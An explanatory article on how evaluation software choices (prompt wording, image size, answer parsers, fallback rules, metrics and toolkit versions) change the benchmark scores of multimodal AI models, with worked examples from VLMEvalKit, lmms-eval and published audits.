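# How evaluation software changes the benchmark scores of multimodal AI models

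## What happens between an image question and a published score?

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, and sometimes video or audio, as well as text. Developers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and the published score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. The evaluation harness is the code and settings used to word the prompt, resize the image, run the model, look for an answer in its output and grade that answer. (An agent harness is different software that gives a model tools and memory.) Two laboratories can publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark because they used different evaluation harnesses.

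Grading is hard because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two wordings mean the same thing are the models being tested. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem. Benchmark designers mostly avoid it by restricting the answer to a letter, to yes or no, or to a few words that code can compare with a reference. All seven benchmarks below, which recur in research on harnesses, restrict answers in this way. *MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes most of them in more detail.

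| Benchmark | What it asks about | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | College-level problems in six broad fields, from engineering to medicine | Mostly a letter |
| MMStar | 1,500 questions that a model should not be able to answer without the image | A letter |
| MMBench | Twenty abilities, from locating objects to social reasoning | A letter |
| POPE | Whether a named object appears in a photograph | Yes or no |
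| OCRBench | Text in images, including irregular and partly hidden lettering | A few words |
| DocVQA | Information in images of industry documents | A few words |
| MMAD | Industrial parts, including whether a part is defective | A letter |

### One question, step by step

Take a bar chart of monthly rainfall in four cities and the question "Which city had the most rain in March?" The options are A. Bergen, B. Oslo, C. Turku and D. Malmö, and the right answer is C.

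The harness begins by loading the item. VLMEvalKit, a widely used toolkit (a package that supplies harnesses for many benchmarks), keeps each benchmark in one table, with a row for each question's wording, options, answer and image. According to VLMEvalKit's *Develop new Benchmark / MLLM*, a checksum confirms that the user has the right copy of the table. The user still has to choose which edition and part of the benchmark to use. In *VLMEvalKit*, Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024) used MMMU's validation questions but MMBench's test questions for the toolkit's public leaderboard.

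Next, the software sets the size at which the model receives the chart. EvalScope, an evaluation framework that can run VLMEvalKit underneath, sends the original by default, but one setting scales every image to a chosen size. At 224 by 224 pixels, for example, the city names under the bars may be illegible. A toolkit's defaults can also differ from those of the model's developers. For the Qwen-VL family of models, VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart* lists a minimum of about 1.0 million pixels per image and a maximum of about 12.8 million, while Qwen's official demo uses a range of about 0.2 million to 1.0 million. Because the toolkit's minimum is the demo's maximum, almost no image reaches the model at the same size under both. The toolkit doubles the area of an 800 by 600 pixel chart, which would stay roughly the same size in the demo.

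The software then turns the question into a prompt. VLMEvalKit's default multiple-choice prompt puts any hint first, then the question and the lettered options, and ends with "Please select the correct answer from the options above." It doesn't ask for only a letter. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) points out that MMAD's released prompt does: "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly." Developers can also add a prompt for their own model to VLMEvalKit, which overrides the benchmark's prompt. Two models in the same results table may therefore have received differently worded questions. The developers of the model Youtu-VL scored it with a modified VLMEvalKit that asked for step-by-step reasoning on some benchmarks and a direct answer on others (*Youtu-VL*, 2026).

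Two settings matter most when the model generates its reply: the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the maximum length. EvalScope's defaults are a temperature of 0 and 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Hasan and Lwowski also used temperature 0, but allowed only 16 tokens on benchmarks with letter answers and up to 768 where the model reasons first. With a 16-token limit, a model that starts by describing the chart may be cut off before it answers. VLMEvalKit's maintainers also warn users that different versions of the underlying libraries can produce results that differ from the leaderboard's.

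Suppose the model replies, "The tallest bar for March belongs to Turku." The parser, the code that looks for the chosen answer, has to turn this into a letter. A parser that accepts only letters finds nothing, so the model gets no credit even though its reply is right. A parser that also searches for the text of the options, as VLMEvalKit's does, finds "Turku" and returns C, which is marked correct.

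Suppose instead that the model wrote "The chart compares rainfall in four Nordic cities." It has not chosen an option, so even a perfect parser comes up empty, and the fallback takes over. Hasan and Lwowski read the released scoring code of eight benchmarks and found several different fallbacks:

- The code for MathVision, a mathematics benchmark, marks the reply wrong (an abstaining rule).
- MMMU's code picks an option at random, and so gives credit for about a quarter of unreadable replies to four-option questions.
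- MMAD's code assigns whichever option's text most resembles the reply, however weak the resemblance (a closest-option rule).
- POPE's code records a "yes".

The non-compliance rate is the share of replies that reach this fallback. If a model often gives rambling replies, changing the fallback can shift its accuracy substantially, by up to 22 percentage points in Hasan and Lwowski's tests.

Finally, the harness averages the results, either over all questions or over categories. If a model gets 80% of 900 chart questions and 40% of 100 map questions, its accuracy is 76% over all questions and 60% as the mean of the two categories. Biderman and colleagues report that this choice changes scores by several points on MMLU, a text benchmark with 57 subjects. VLMEvalKit also offers circular evaluation, which presents a four-option question four times with the options rotated and gives credit only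 if the model is right every time. Random guessing then earns about 0.4% instead of 25%.

### Which choices can be tested on stored replies

The whole procedure fits in one line. Let $M$ be the model, $D$ the set of $n$ items, each with an input $x_i$ and a reference answer $y_i$, and $H$ the harness. Then

$$\mathrm{Score}(M, D, H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(r_i, y_i), \qquad r_i = M_g\big(p(x_i)\big), \qquad H = (p, g, s).$$

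Here $p$ prepares the image and the prompt, $g$ stands for the generation settings, $r_i$ is the reply, and $s$ is the scoring rule, which combines parser, fallback and metric. Averaging by category would add weights to the sum. *LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a benchmark score in nearly the same way, as the average of a scoring function over a model's replies, but its notation has no $p$ or $g$, so input preparation is treated as part of the model. This does no harm as long as everyone uses the same harness, but in a comparison across harnesses it attributes effects of the software to the model.

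Choices in $p$ are input-side choices, which change what the model receives and so may change what it writes. Generation settings belong with them in practice, because changing one also means running the model again. Choices in $s$ are scoring-side choices, which affect only how a finished reply is graded.

The distinction matters for experiments. A researcher can run the model once, save the replies, and apply a second scoring rule $s'$ to the same text. The gap is then

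$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s'(r_i, y_i) - s(r_i, y_i)\big],$$

and since every $r_i$ is identical in both runs, the scoring rule accounts for all of it. There is also a ceiling. If the two rules share a parser and differ only in their fallback, they can disagree only on replies the parser could not read, so the gap cannot exceed the non-compliance rate. A model with 2% unreadable replies can gain or lose at most 2 points.

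Existing software makes such tests easy. VLMEvalKit has a mode that only generates replies, and its grading functions take a file of saved replies as input. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes OmniEvaluator, which stores the raw reply and the extracted answer in separate fields of each record so that anyone can see at which stage a point was won or lost.

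Changing an input, such as the prompt or image size, requires new replies, and a change in the score may then have more than one cause. If adding "answer with the letter only" raises accuracy by 5 points, the instruction may have changed which answers the model picks, or it may have led the model to give the same answers in a form the parser can read. Telling which happened requires reading the replies.

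### Three ways to grade a choice

The rainfall example used parsed text: the model writes "C. Turku", the code extracts C, and C matches the reference.

In likelihood scoring, the harness selects the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without reading a written reply. If the probabilities for A to D are 0.10, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.30, the answer is C, whatever the model would have written. Fu and colleagues describe a variant that uses only the first token the model would generate. Other variants compare the options by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. Likelihood scoring always produces an answer, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not expose, as Biderman and colleagues note. It also does not fit neatly into either side of the harness, because it leaves the question unchanged but cannot be computed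 from saved text alone.

Likelihood scoring and text parsing can give the same model different scores. Zhang and colleagues cite this as one reason published scores were not comparable. One research group had counted an answer as correct when the right option had the lowest perplexity, while another had required the generated text to match the right letter. Zhang and colleagues do not consider either method best, but they think a comparison has to use the same one throughout.

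The third method uses a judge, a language model that reads the reply. Given the options and the sentence about the tallest bar, it returns C. VLMEvalKit tries exact matching first and calls a judge only if that fails and the user has supplied an access key for one. Without a key, the toolkit uses exact matching alone, so the score can depend on whether the user supplied one. A verifier is a judge that sees the question, the reference and the reply, and decides only whether the reply is correct. With either kind of judge, a test on stored replies isolates the effect of the scoring rule only if the judge also stays fixed. Lee and colleagues warn that commercial judges change as their providers update them.

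### Metrics for short answers

OCRBench and DocVQA have no answer options, so the harness compares the model's short reply with a short reference answer. Exact match gives 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. With the reference "1,240 mm", the reply "1240 mm" scores 0 unless the harness strips commas before comparing.

ANLS, or average normalised Levenshtein similarity, gives partial credit. The Levenshtein distance $d$ between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a number between 0 and 1, and the score for an item is

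$$s(r, y) = 1 - \frac{d(r, y)}{\max(|r|, |y|)} \quad \text{if that fraction is below } \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is usually 0.5. ANLS was meant to tolerate small errors in reading text, so "Turkv" scores 0.8 when the correct answer is "Turku". But it doesn't measure meaning, so the wrong date "March 2018" scores 0.9 when the correct answer is "March 2019". If the reference answer is "86 mm", the correct response "The bar shows 86 mm" scores 0 because 14 of its 19 characters are extra. Lee and colleagues add that two frameworks can both report "ANLS" but use different thresholds.

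Relaxed numeric accuracy, common for questions about charts, accepts any number within a set tolerance of the reference, usually 5%. If the reference is 86, a reply of 89 counts as correct and 92 does not. The tolerance makes sense for reading the height of a bar, but it would also accept 1950 when the correct answer is the year 2019.

### The toolkits and what they promise

Three toolkits supply most of the harnesses in this field. The oldest is lm-evaluation-harness, which the research group EleutherAI maintains mainly for text models. Biderman and colleagues, who develop it, call it an orchestration library, meant to run any benchmark on any model reliably without prescribing which benchmarks matter. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used it to run its Open LLM Leaderboard. The developers added image input as a prototype in September 2024 and pointed users to lmms-eval for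 anything broader. The package page for the May 2026 release, EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026), still carries that notice.

The second toolkit, lmms-eval, began in March 2024 as a fork of lm-evaluation-harness, a separate project built on a copy of its code. *Accelerating the Development of Large Multimodal Models with LMMs-Eval*, by the toolkit's makers, LMMs-Lab, explains that the team behind the LLaVA models was testing hundreds of partly trained versions a week on 20 to 30 datasets, and separate scripts for each dataset could not keep up. LMMs-Lab also wanted scores to be comparable. In the project's README, EvolvingLMMs-Lab's *LMMs-Eval* (2024), the maintainers complain that two teams testing one model on one benchmark "routinely report different results", and promise that their own pipeline will produce the same numbers every time.

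The team that made MMBench developed VLMEvalKit with outside contributors. Duan and colleagues built it because small research groups struggled to prepare data from dozens of repositories with conflicting software requirements. It now covers more than 450 model configurations and 335 benchmarks, and its results appear on the OpenVLM Leaderboard.

VLMEvalKit's README, *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models*, lists only one thing the code "is not designed to" do: reproduce the exact accuracy reported in the original papers of all third-party benchmarks. It gives two reasons. First, VLMEvalKit has every model generate text, whereas some benchmarks prescribe another method (SEEDBench, for example, uses perplexity). Second, it uses the same prompt template for all models by default, whereas some models have their own templates, not all of which the toolkit includes. The passage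 appears in both a May 2024 copy of the README and the current one, whose latest news entry dates from April 2026.

The same README lists "easy to reproduce" results among the toolkit's goals. The two statements are compatible, because reproducing a VLMEvalKit number with VLMEvalKit is a different task from reproducing a benchmark paper's number with it. Even reproducing a VLMEvalKit number requires knowing which version of the toolkit produced it. In August 2025 the maintainers changed the answer-matching code to pass more replies to the judge model, and reported that multiple-choice scores rose slightly as a result.

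## Do two toolkits give the same model the same score?

When lmms-eval and VLMEvalKit each use their own prompt for a benchmark, their scores for the same model are often within three points of each other. If both use a vaguer prompt instead, the same model can score 86% in one toolkit and 0% in the other. Both results come from an experiment that Lee and colleagues published in September 2026 with their OmniEvaluator software.

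The comparison used two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, an Alibaba model that accepts text, images, audio and video. The smaller version has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and the larger about 7 billion. On each of five image benchmarks, each model got four scores, one for every combination of two toolkits and two prompt conditions. In the first condition, each toolkit used its usual instruction, such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." In the second, both used the same vague instruction, "Please Answer the question in an appropriate format."

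The table below gives the native scores, meaning those from each toolkit's own scoring code, for two of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | lmms-eval, usual prompt | lmms-eval, vague prompt | VLMEvalKit, usual prompt | VLMEvalKit, vague prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 3B | 88.8 | 59.2 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| POPE | 7B | 88.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| OCRBench | 3B | 82.2 | 82.1 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
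| OCRBench | 7B | 80.5 | 83.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |

For every cell, Lee and colleagues also had a verifier grade the same replies for meaning. If the verifier accepts most replies and the native score is near zero, the scoring code is rejecting correct answers. Comparing cells is harder because the sample replies in the paper's appendix differ between prompts, so changing the prompt altered the replies as well as their grades, even though the paper says scores swing by up to 88 points on "the same model outputs".

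### Why a POPE score fell to zero

POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would earn about 50%. A score of 0.0 can't mean that the 7B model was bad at recognising objects.

The appendix has a sample reply for each condition. Under lmms-eval's usual prompt the model wrote "Yes" and got credit. Under the vague prompt it wrote "Yes, there is a snowboard in the image" and added a sentence about the person riding it. The reference answer was "yes", but lmms-eval marked the reply wrong, apparently because its scoring code accepts only the bare word. The verifier marked it right. Over the whole benchmark the verifier gave the model 87.1 under the vague prompt and 88.4 under the usual one, so its answers had hardly become less accurate. (The verifier makes mistakes too, but not nearly enough to account for an 87-point gap.)

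VLMEvalKit's score survived because its code is less strict. According to the documentation for VLMEvalKit, when the user has not set up a judge model, the toolkit looks for "Yes" or "No" in the reply. A longer sentence that contains one of these words is still readable. The vague prompt cost the 7B model 88.4 points in lmms-eval and 1.2 points in VLMEvalKit:

$$(88.4 - 0.0) - (87.6 - 86.4) = 87.2.$$

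So 87.2 points of the fall come from combining this prompt with this scoring code. The prompt lowered the score only slightly with the other toolkit, and lmms-eval's scoring code worked well with the prompt it was written for.

The 3B model's lmms-eval score fell less, from 88.8 to 59.2, while the verifier gave it 88.8 both times. Presumably about two thirds of its correct replies were still a bare "yes" or "no". The larger model wrote full sentences more consistently, which the scoring code penalised.

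The vague prompt also changed the content of some replies. In VLMEvalKit's sample, where the right answer was "yes", the 7B model gave the coordinates of a bottle in a markup tag and never wrote "yes" or "no". VLMEvalKit marked this wrong, but the verifier accepted it. Giving a bottle's location implies that there is one. POPE's original scoring code, which records a "yes" for any reply it can't parse, would also have marked the reply correct.

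### When both toolkits are wrong together

GQA consists of questions about everyday photographs, such as what a fence is made of, with answers of a word or two. VLMEvalKit's scores also fell here between the usual prompt and the vague one, from 70.4 to 29.3 for the 3B model and from 70.1 to 0.9 for the 7B. In the sample replies, "The fence is made of aluminum" scores zero because the reference answer is "aluminum". The verifier's scores for the same VLMEvalKit runs rose slightly between the two prompts, from 64.7 to 66.6 for the 3B model and from 63.1 to 66.0 for the 7B.

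Under the vague prompt, lmms-eval gave the 3B model a score of 28.1, which is 1.2 points from VLMEvalKit's score. Two toolkits can agree because they share a strict matching rule, so their agreement is weak evidence that either score is correct. A researcher who ran both as a cross-check might still have concluded that the model gets fewer than a third of the questions right.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the prompt is "part of the harness rather than a neutral wrapper", and the POPE and GQA results support this. A toolkit's instruction and scoring code are designed to work together, so replacing only one can make the score meaningless.

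### Why OCRBench scores differ by more than 50 points

The prompt made little difference on OCRBench, but both models scored more than 80 with lmms-eval and about 25 with VLMEvalKit. Lee and colleagues cite this gap as an example of the two toolkits using different parsers, but VLMEvalKit's code suggests another explanation.

*Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, a model checkpoint posted publicly with evaluation software, includes an older copy of that code. For most questions, the OCRBench scorer converts the reply and the reference to lower case and gives credit if the reference appears anywhere in the reply. If the reference is "CENTRE", the reply "The sign reads Centre" is marked correct. EvalScope's documentation page *ocr bench* describes the same kind of rule. A parser this lenient could produce a score of 25 only if about three quarters of the replies lacked the right text, but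 the verifier accepted about 85% of the replies.

A difference in metric is also unlikely, because VLMEvalKit's scorer counts correct replies and lmms-eval's results are close to the share of replies that the verifier accepted.

That leaves the scale. OCRBench has 1,000 questions, and the scorer returns seven numbers with different maximums:

- text recognition, out of 300
- questions about text in scenes, out of 200
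- questions about documents, out of 200
- extraction of key information, out of 200
- handwritten mathematical expressions, out of 100
- the total, out of 1,000
- the total divided by ten, out of 100

OmniEvaluator connects to each toolkit through an adapter, a short piece of code that translates the toolkit's output into a common format. To show one score out of 100, some part of the software has to pick the last number in this list. Two simple mistakes would give almost exactly the scores in the table. One is to take the first number, text recognition, and divide it by ten, so that 252 correct out of 300 becomes 25.2. The other is to average all seven numbers and divide by ten. If $F$ is the total out of 1,000, the five category scores add up to $F$, and the result is

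$$\frac{1}{10} \cdot \frac{F + F + F/10}{7} = 0.03F.$$

A total of 840 then becomes 25.2, and 853 becomes 25.6. By coincidence, both mistakes shrink a percentage to 30% of its correct value. Correcting either one gives 84.0% for the 7B model and 85.3% for the 3B model. The verifier's figures for these runs are about 85% for both models. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues report an OCRBench score of 847 out of 1,000 for the 7B model.

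So the gap probably comes from the scale, not the parser, but this is an inference from arithmetic and an old copy of the code. The paper does not specify which of the seven numbers its table uses, and its appendix has sample replies only for GQA and POPE. VLMEvalKit's scorer may also have changed since that copy. If the inference is right, the two toolkits agree on OCRBench to within four points, and their largest gap under a shared prompt, apart from POPE's, is a reporting error.

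### Smaller gaps in re-scored results

Most people who compare scores across harnesses run someone else's model with their own code and check the result against the published number. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) did this with text models in *dQwen3.5*. They had built a family of diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words instead of going strictly from left to right. To check their harness, they re-scored four models from other teams and compared 18 results with those teams' published scores.

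The median difference between the new and published scores was about two points. Sixteen of the 18 new scores were within five points of the published ones, and the other two were off by about 13. Twelve of the new scores were clearly lower and five were higher. One likely reason is that developers choose settings that suit their own model, whereas Xue and colleagues used the same generation settings for every model.

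LLaDA-8B, the closest match, supports this. Its developers had used generation settings much like those of Xue and colleagues, and all four of its scores were within two points of the published ones. CoDA's developers had allowed shorter outputs and given the model no worked examples, and all four of its scores were lower than the published ones, by 1.4 to 5.0 points.

The two large gaps are both on coding benchmarks:

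- On HumanEval, Dream-7B scored 44.5, against a published 57.9. Its developers had generated up to 512 tokens with some randomness, and had run a separate program to clean up the code before testing it.
- On MBPP, Dream-Coder-7B scored 62.4, against a published 75.9. Its developers had used a 378-problem edition of the benchmark, while Xue and colleagues used 500 problems.

Xue and colleagues attribute both gaps to choices about generation and post-processing. But according to their own notes, the two MBPP scores come from different sets of problems, which is a more basic difference. They don't report changing these settings one at a time, so it is unclear how many of the 13 points each one accounts for.

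MBPP's standard prompt uses special markers to show where a solution begins and ends. Replacing these with ordinary code formatting, and changing nothing else, changed MBPP scores by −1.4 to +6.2 points. Smaller models generally gained more, while some of the larger ones lost a little. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

### Reports from users and maintainers

Toolkit users have complained about mismatched scores for years. In May 2024, VLMEvalKit's public issue list included a report of a large gap between the validation accuracy measured with the toolkit and the model's published accuracy. In March 2024, another user wrote that the code for grading MMMU's open questions was "completely wrong". These reports are harder to interpret than a controlled comparison because their titles alone don't establish whether the toolkit, the user's settings or the published score was at fault.

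The README reproduced in *lmms eval VLR* describes an attempt by lmms-eval's maintainers to reproduce the published results of LLaVA-1.5, an early open multimodal model. They found that different versions of PyTorch and CUDA, the software that runs a model's calculations on graphics chips, caused small variations in the results. They publish an installation script and a record of their software environment so that others can match it.

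An exact match may not be possible for a whole table of models at once. Some models fail to run on certain versions of transformers, the library that loads and runs them, so a newer README for VLMEvalKit recommends different versions for different model families, such as 4.33.0 for the original Qwen series. Two rows of a results table can therefore come from different versions of the library, even if one person ran both with the same copy of the toolkit.

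Updates can also change how a toolkit processes replies. In September 2025, VLMEvalKit's maintainers changed how it handles replies from models that write out their reasoning before answering. This came a month after the change to answer matching that slightly raised multiple-choice scores. The maintainers recommended the new option for accurate evaluation but did not say how much it changed any score, so anyone comparing results from before and after the September change has no correction to apply.

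### Two small models from one family

The vague prompt in Lee and colleagues' experiment is a stress test. Neither toolkit uses it by default, so the 88-point fall on POPE doesn't show how far two published scores usually differ. The comparison under the usual prompts is closer to normal practice, and it found gaps of less than three points on POPE, MMStar and RealWorldQA. The experiment also doesn't show how often researchers pair a prompt with scoring code written for a different one.

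Both models belong to the same family and probably learned similar habits about when to answer in a word and when to write a sentence. A model that always replied with a bare "yes" or "no" would have kept its POPE score in both toolkits, while one that always explained itself might have lost points even under the usual prompts. The paper gives one score per cell, with no repeated runs or error bars, so differences of a point or two could be noise. Switching toolkits can also change several things at once, including how the question is worded and how the image is processed, so a small gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

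The paper's dashboard includes larger models, scored with OmniEvaluator's built-in harness, and one score looks like the result of another harness failure. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.3% on MMBench, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 90.3%. Guessing on four-option questions would earn about 25%. Lee and colleagues do not explain the result. The cause could be failed requests or replies cut off before the answer, but the score alone is not enough to tell which.

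## How is the chosen option read from the reply, and what if none can be found?

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the parser and the fallback together form the scorer. For a question with $k$ options, the scorer is a function

$$s(r) \in \{1, \dots, k, \bot\},$$

where $r$ is the reply and $\bot$ means "no answer", which earns no credit. Many published scorers never return $\bot$, so they assign an option even to a reply that chose none.

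Hasan and Lwowski give an example from MMAD, the benchmark of industrial parts. The question is whether a part is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No". The model replies, "The object is a nail." A person would say the model hasn't answered. The table below shows how five rules in current use would treat the reply.

| Rule | Option it assigns | Credit if the part is defective | Credit if it is not |
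|---|---|---|---|
| Closest option | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Random option | Yes or No, by chance | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |
| Default class | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Abstaining | None | 0 | 0 |
| Likelihood | Whichever the model finds more probable | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The closest-option rule picks "Yes" because of its spelling. MMAD's code uses a function from Python's standard library that defines the similarity of two strings as $2m/t$, where $m$ is the number of characters that match in order and $t$ is the combined length. The reply has 21 characters. It shares an "e" and a later "s" with "Yes", for a similarity of $4/24 \approx 0.17$, but only an "o" with "No", for $2/23 \approx 0.09$. By default, Python rejects any match below 0.6, which would have ruled out both options. MMAD's code lowers this threshold to 0, so it selects "Yes" and the model gets credit whenever the part is defective.

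Some researchers avoid assigning an option. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), a study of text models that had to answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, gave 0.25 points for every invalid reply to a four-option question. This is the average score from picking at random, without the noise. The researchers thought their unusual prompts had probably caused the invalid replies, so marking them wrong would be unfair. They also repeated every experiment with invalid replies marked wrong, and their claims held. *MMT-Bench* (2024), a broad multimodal benchmark, instead records the letter Z, which is never correct, to avoid random assignment.

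### The released code of eight benchmarks

Hasan and Lwowski ran the official scoring code of eight published benchmarks on replies from five open models: Pixtral-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each model answered each question once. The researchers scored the saved replies twice, once with the benchmark's own fallback and once with an abstaining rule. The difference between the two scores is the credit that the fallback adds.

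The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest of the five models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Treatment of an unreadable reply | Unreadable replies | Points the fallback adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | Industrial parts | Picks the closest option | 0–37% | 0–22.0 |
| PMC-VQA | Medical images | Picks the closest option | 0–61% | 0–9.7 |
| OmniMedVQA | Medical images | Picks the closest option | 1–39% | 0.5–8.3 |
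| MMMU | College-level problems | Picks a random option | 4–27% | 0.7–8.7 |
| ScienceQA | School science | Picks a random option | 7–84% | 2.7–30.3 |
| POPE | Objects in photographs | Records "yes" | 0–5% | 0–2.5 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | Picks the closest option, after a language model has tried to extract the answer | 1–4% | 0.4–1.7 |
| MathVision | Mathematics with images | Marks it wrong | 54–69% | 0 |

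The audit covers only open models of at most 13 billion parameters, which the researchers compressed to 4 bits per parameter to fit on one 16 GB graphics card. Compression could have made the models worse at following instructions, but they still did not follow them when tested at 8 bits.

*MMMU* (2023) states that the scorer makes a random selection "as a remedy" when it finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question. *PMC-VQA* (2023) names the matching function and explains that it chooses the most similar option. Hasan and Lwowski therefore overstate their case when they conclude that these scores depend on a grading choice "no paper wrote down". Their audit's narrower claim, that none of the papers reports how much accuracy came from the fallback, does hold for *MMMU*.

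### Where 22 points on MMAD come from

MMAD's official rule gives Pixtral 65.6% and Llama 74.1%. If the scorer marks unreadable replies wrong instead, Pixtral gets 44.4% and Llama 52.2%. The differences are 21.2 and 22.0 points, each with a margin of error of about two points either way. The other three models score exactly the same under both rules, because the parser could read all their replies and the official rule's fallback never ran.

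MMAD's prompt asks for the option's letter, but Pixtral didn't give one on 489 of 1,670 questions. One of those replies included the words "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly".

The effect of a fallback, compared with marking unreadable replies wrong, is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{points added} = c \times h,$$

where $c$ is the non-compliance rate and $h$ is the share of unreadable replies for which the fallback happens to pick the right option. For Pixtral on MMAD, $c$ is 29.3% and $h$ works out at 72%. For Llama, $c$ is 37% and $h$ about 60%. A coin flip would have an $h$ of 50%. The closest-option rule does better than that because it tends to land on "Yes", and "Yes" is the more common answer in MMAD.

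This also explains why similar rates of unreadable replies can affect scores very differently. Gemma's replies to MMMU were unreadable 27% of the time, almost as often as Pixtral's on MMAD, but the fallback added only 4 points. MMMU's fallback picks at random among about four options, so it is right about a quarter of the time. On PMC-VQA, the closest-option rule was right for only 16% of Pixtral's unreadable replies, worse than guessing among four options.

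A random fallback also makes the score noisy. Llama's non-compliance rate on MMMU was 21%, so random picks with a one-in-four success rate would have added about 5 points to its score, but they added 8.7. All five models' gains on MMMU are multiples of 1/150, which suggests that the researchers used 150 questions. If so, 13 of Llama's roughly 31 random picks were correct, when the expected number was eight. Running the same code on the same replies with another random seed would probably have lowered Llama's score.

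Circular evaluation, which repeats each question with the options rotated, would remove most of the credit from random picks. *MMBench* (2023) introduced it to counter guessing and models' tendency to favour certain choices. It gives less protection against the closest-option rule, because rotation changes the letters but not the option texts. A model that replied "The object is a nail." in every rotation would be assigned "Yes" each time, and would get full credit whenever "Yes" was right.

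The audit's 16-token limit explains little of the models' failure to give a letter on MMAD. When Hasan and Lwowski repeated the test with 64 tokens, non-compliance fell only from 29% to 27% for Pixtral and from 37% to 33% for Llama, and the fallback still added 18.3 and 17.1 points, respectively. The models were mostly describing the image or answering in words. A short limit can ruin a score in other cases, by cutting a model off before it reaches an answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open models, Verma (2026) raised the limit for Qwen3-8B from eight tokens to 1,024 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and accuracy rose from 0.08% to 93.18%.

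MathVision has the highest average non-compliance of the eight benchmarks, about 60%, but its fallback adds nothing to any model's score. This is true by definition, because MathVision's official rule is the same abstaining rule that the audit uses for comparison. Unreadable replies inflate a score only if the fallback gives some of them credit, but they can still make a score too low. Pixtral cannot score above 31% on MathVision, however many problems it solved, because 69% of its replies are unreadable.

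### What the models had answered

To find out which MMAD verdict was more accurate, Hasan and Lwowski had two people read 130 of Pixtral's and Llama's replies, including 110 that the parser could not read. The readers saw the question, the options and the reply, but not the right answer or any rule's verdict. For each reply, they recorded which option the model had chosen, or that it had chosen none or contradicted itself. One reader had helped write the audit, and the other did not know its hypothesis. They agreed on 38 of the 40 replies they both labelled.

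In the 110 unreadable replies, the model committed to an option only 23% of the time and stated the right answer in words, such as "No.", 17% of the time. The closest-option rule marked 72% of these replies correct, which was 55 points too high. The abstaining rule marked all of them wrong, so its score was 17 points too low but much closer to the correct one.

Some of the unearned credit may have gone to models that had the right answer but failed to write it down. Hasan and Lwowski checked this by taking the replies in which the reader had found no single chosen option and seeing which option the model gave a higher probability. For Pixtral, it was the right option in 26 of 52 cases, exactly what chance would give. For Llama, it was the right option in 24 of 34. They treat this as weak evidence, because a higher probability for one answer word can reflect a model's general bias toward that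 word as well as knowledge of the answer.

These labels are strongest for MMAD, where the options are usually just "Yes" and "No". The only other benchmark with human labels is PMC-VQA, where a person labelled 60 replies. The researchers used those 60 labels to check a judge model, then used the judge model's labels to calculate the PMC-VQA results.

### When the closest option is not the chosen one

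On PMC-VQA, the closest-option rule can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, because its matcher runs on every reply and its match replaces any answer the parser has already found.

Suppose a question asks which kind of scan produced an image, and two of the options are "MRI" and "CT scan". The model replies, "The scan is an MRI." A parser that searches for the option texts finds "MRI". But a matcher that picks the most similar option by Python's similarity measure chooses "CT scan", because the reply contains the word "scan". The reply scores $12/26 \approx 0.46$ against "CT scan" and only $6/22 \approx 0.27$ against "MRI". Longer options and replies create more chances for such accidental matches.

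Hasan and Lwowski separated the matcher's two effects on Llama's score. Filling in answers for unreadable replies raised the score by 2.0 points, while overriding readable ones lowered it by 21.0, for a net loss of 19.0. On 153 of 600 questions, the matcher replaced a right answer found by the parser with a wrong one, though it also corrected some wrong answers, which offset part of this loss. Pixtral gained 9.7 points from filling in answers and lost 2.2 from overrides.

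The labels show the same pattern. On 48 of Llama's replies, PMC-VQA's scorer marked 15 right answers wrong and gave credit for four answers the model had not given. So the closest-option rule raises Llama's score by 22 points on MMAD and lowers it by 19 on PMC-VQA, and no fixed correction could repair both scores.

### Does likelihood scoring avoid the problem?

Likelihood scoring needs no parser. *OmniMedVQA* (2024) uses a version that combines each option with the question and selects the most probable text. The paper justifies this by saying that models have difficulty directly generating correct answers to these medical questions, and that the method reflects their "inherent knowledge". It also acknowledges that the result is not equivalent to the model's response.

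In the audit, Hasan and Lwowski used a simpler version that compares the probabilities of the option letters. On OmniMedVQA, Llama gave "A" the highest probability for 459 of 600 questions, but "A" was right for only 29% of them. Llama's accuracy was 40.3% with this method and 56.5% with the closest-option rule. Scoring by letter failed badly here, but the result doesn't test OmniMedVQA's own method, which scores the text of each option and may not produce the same preference for "A".

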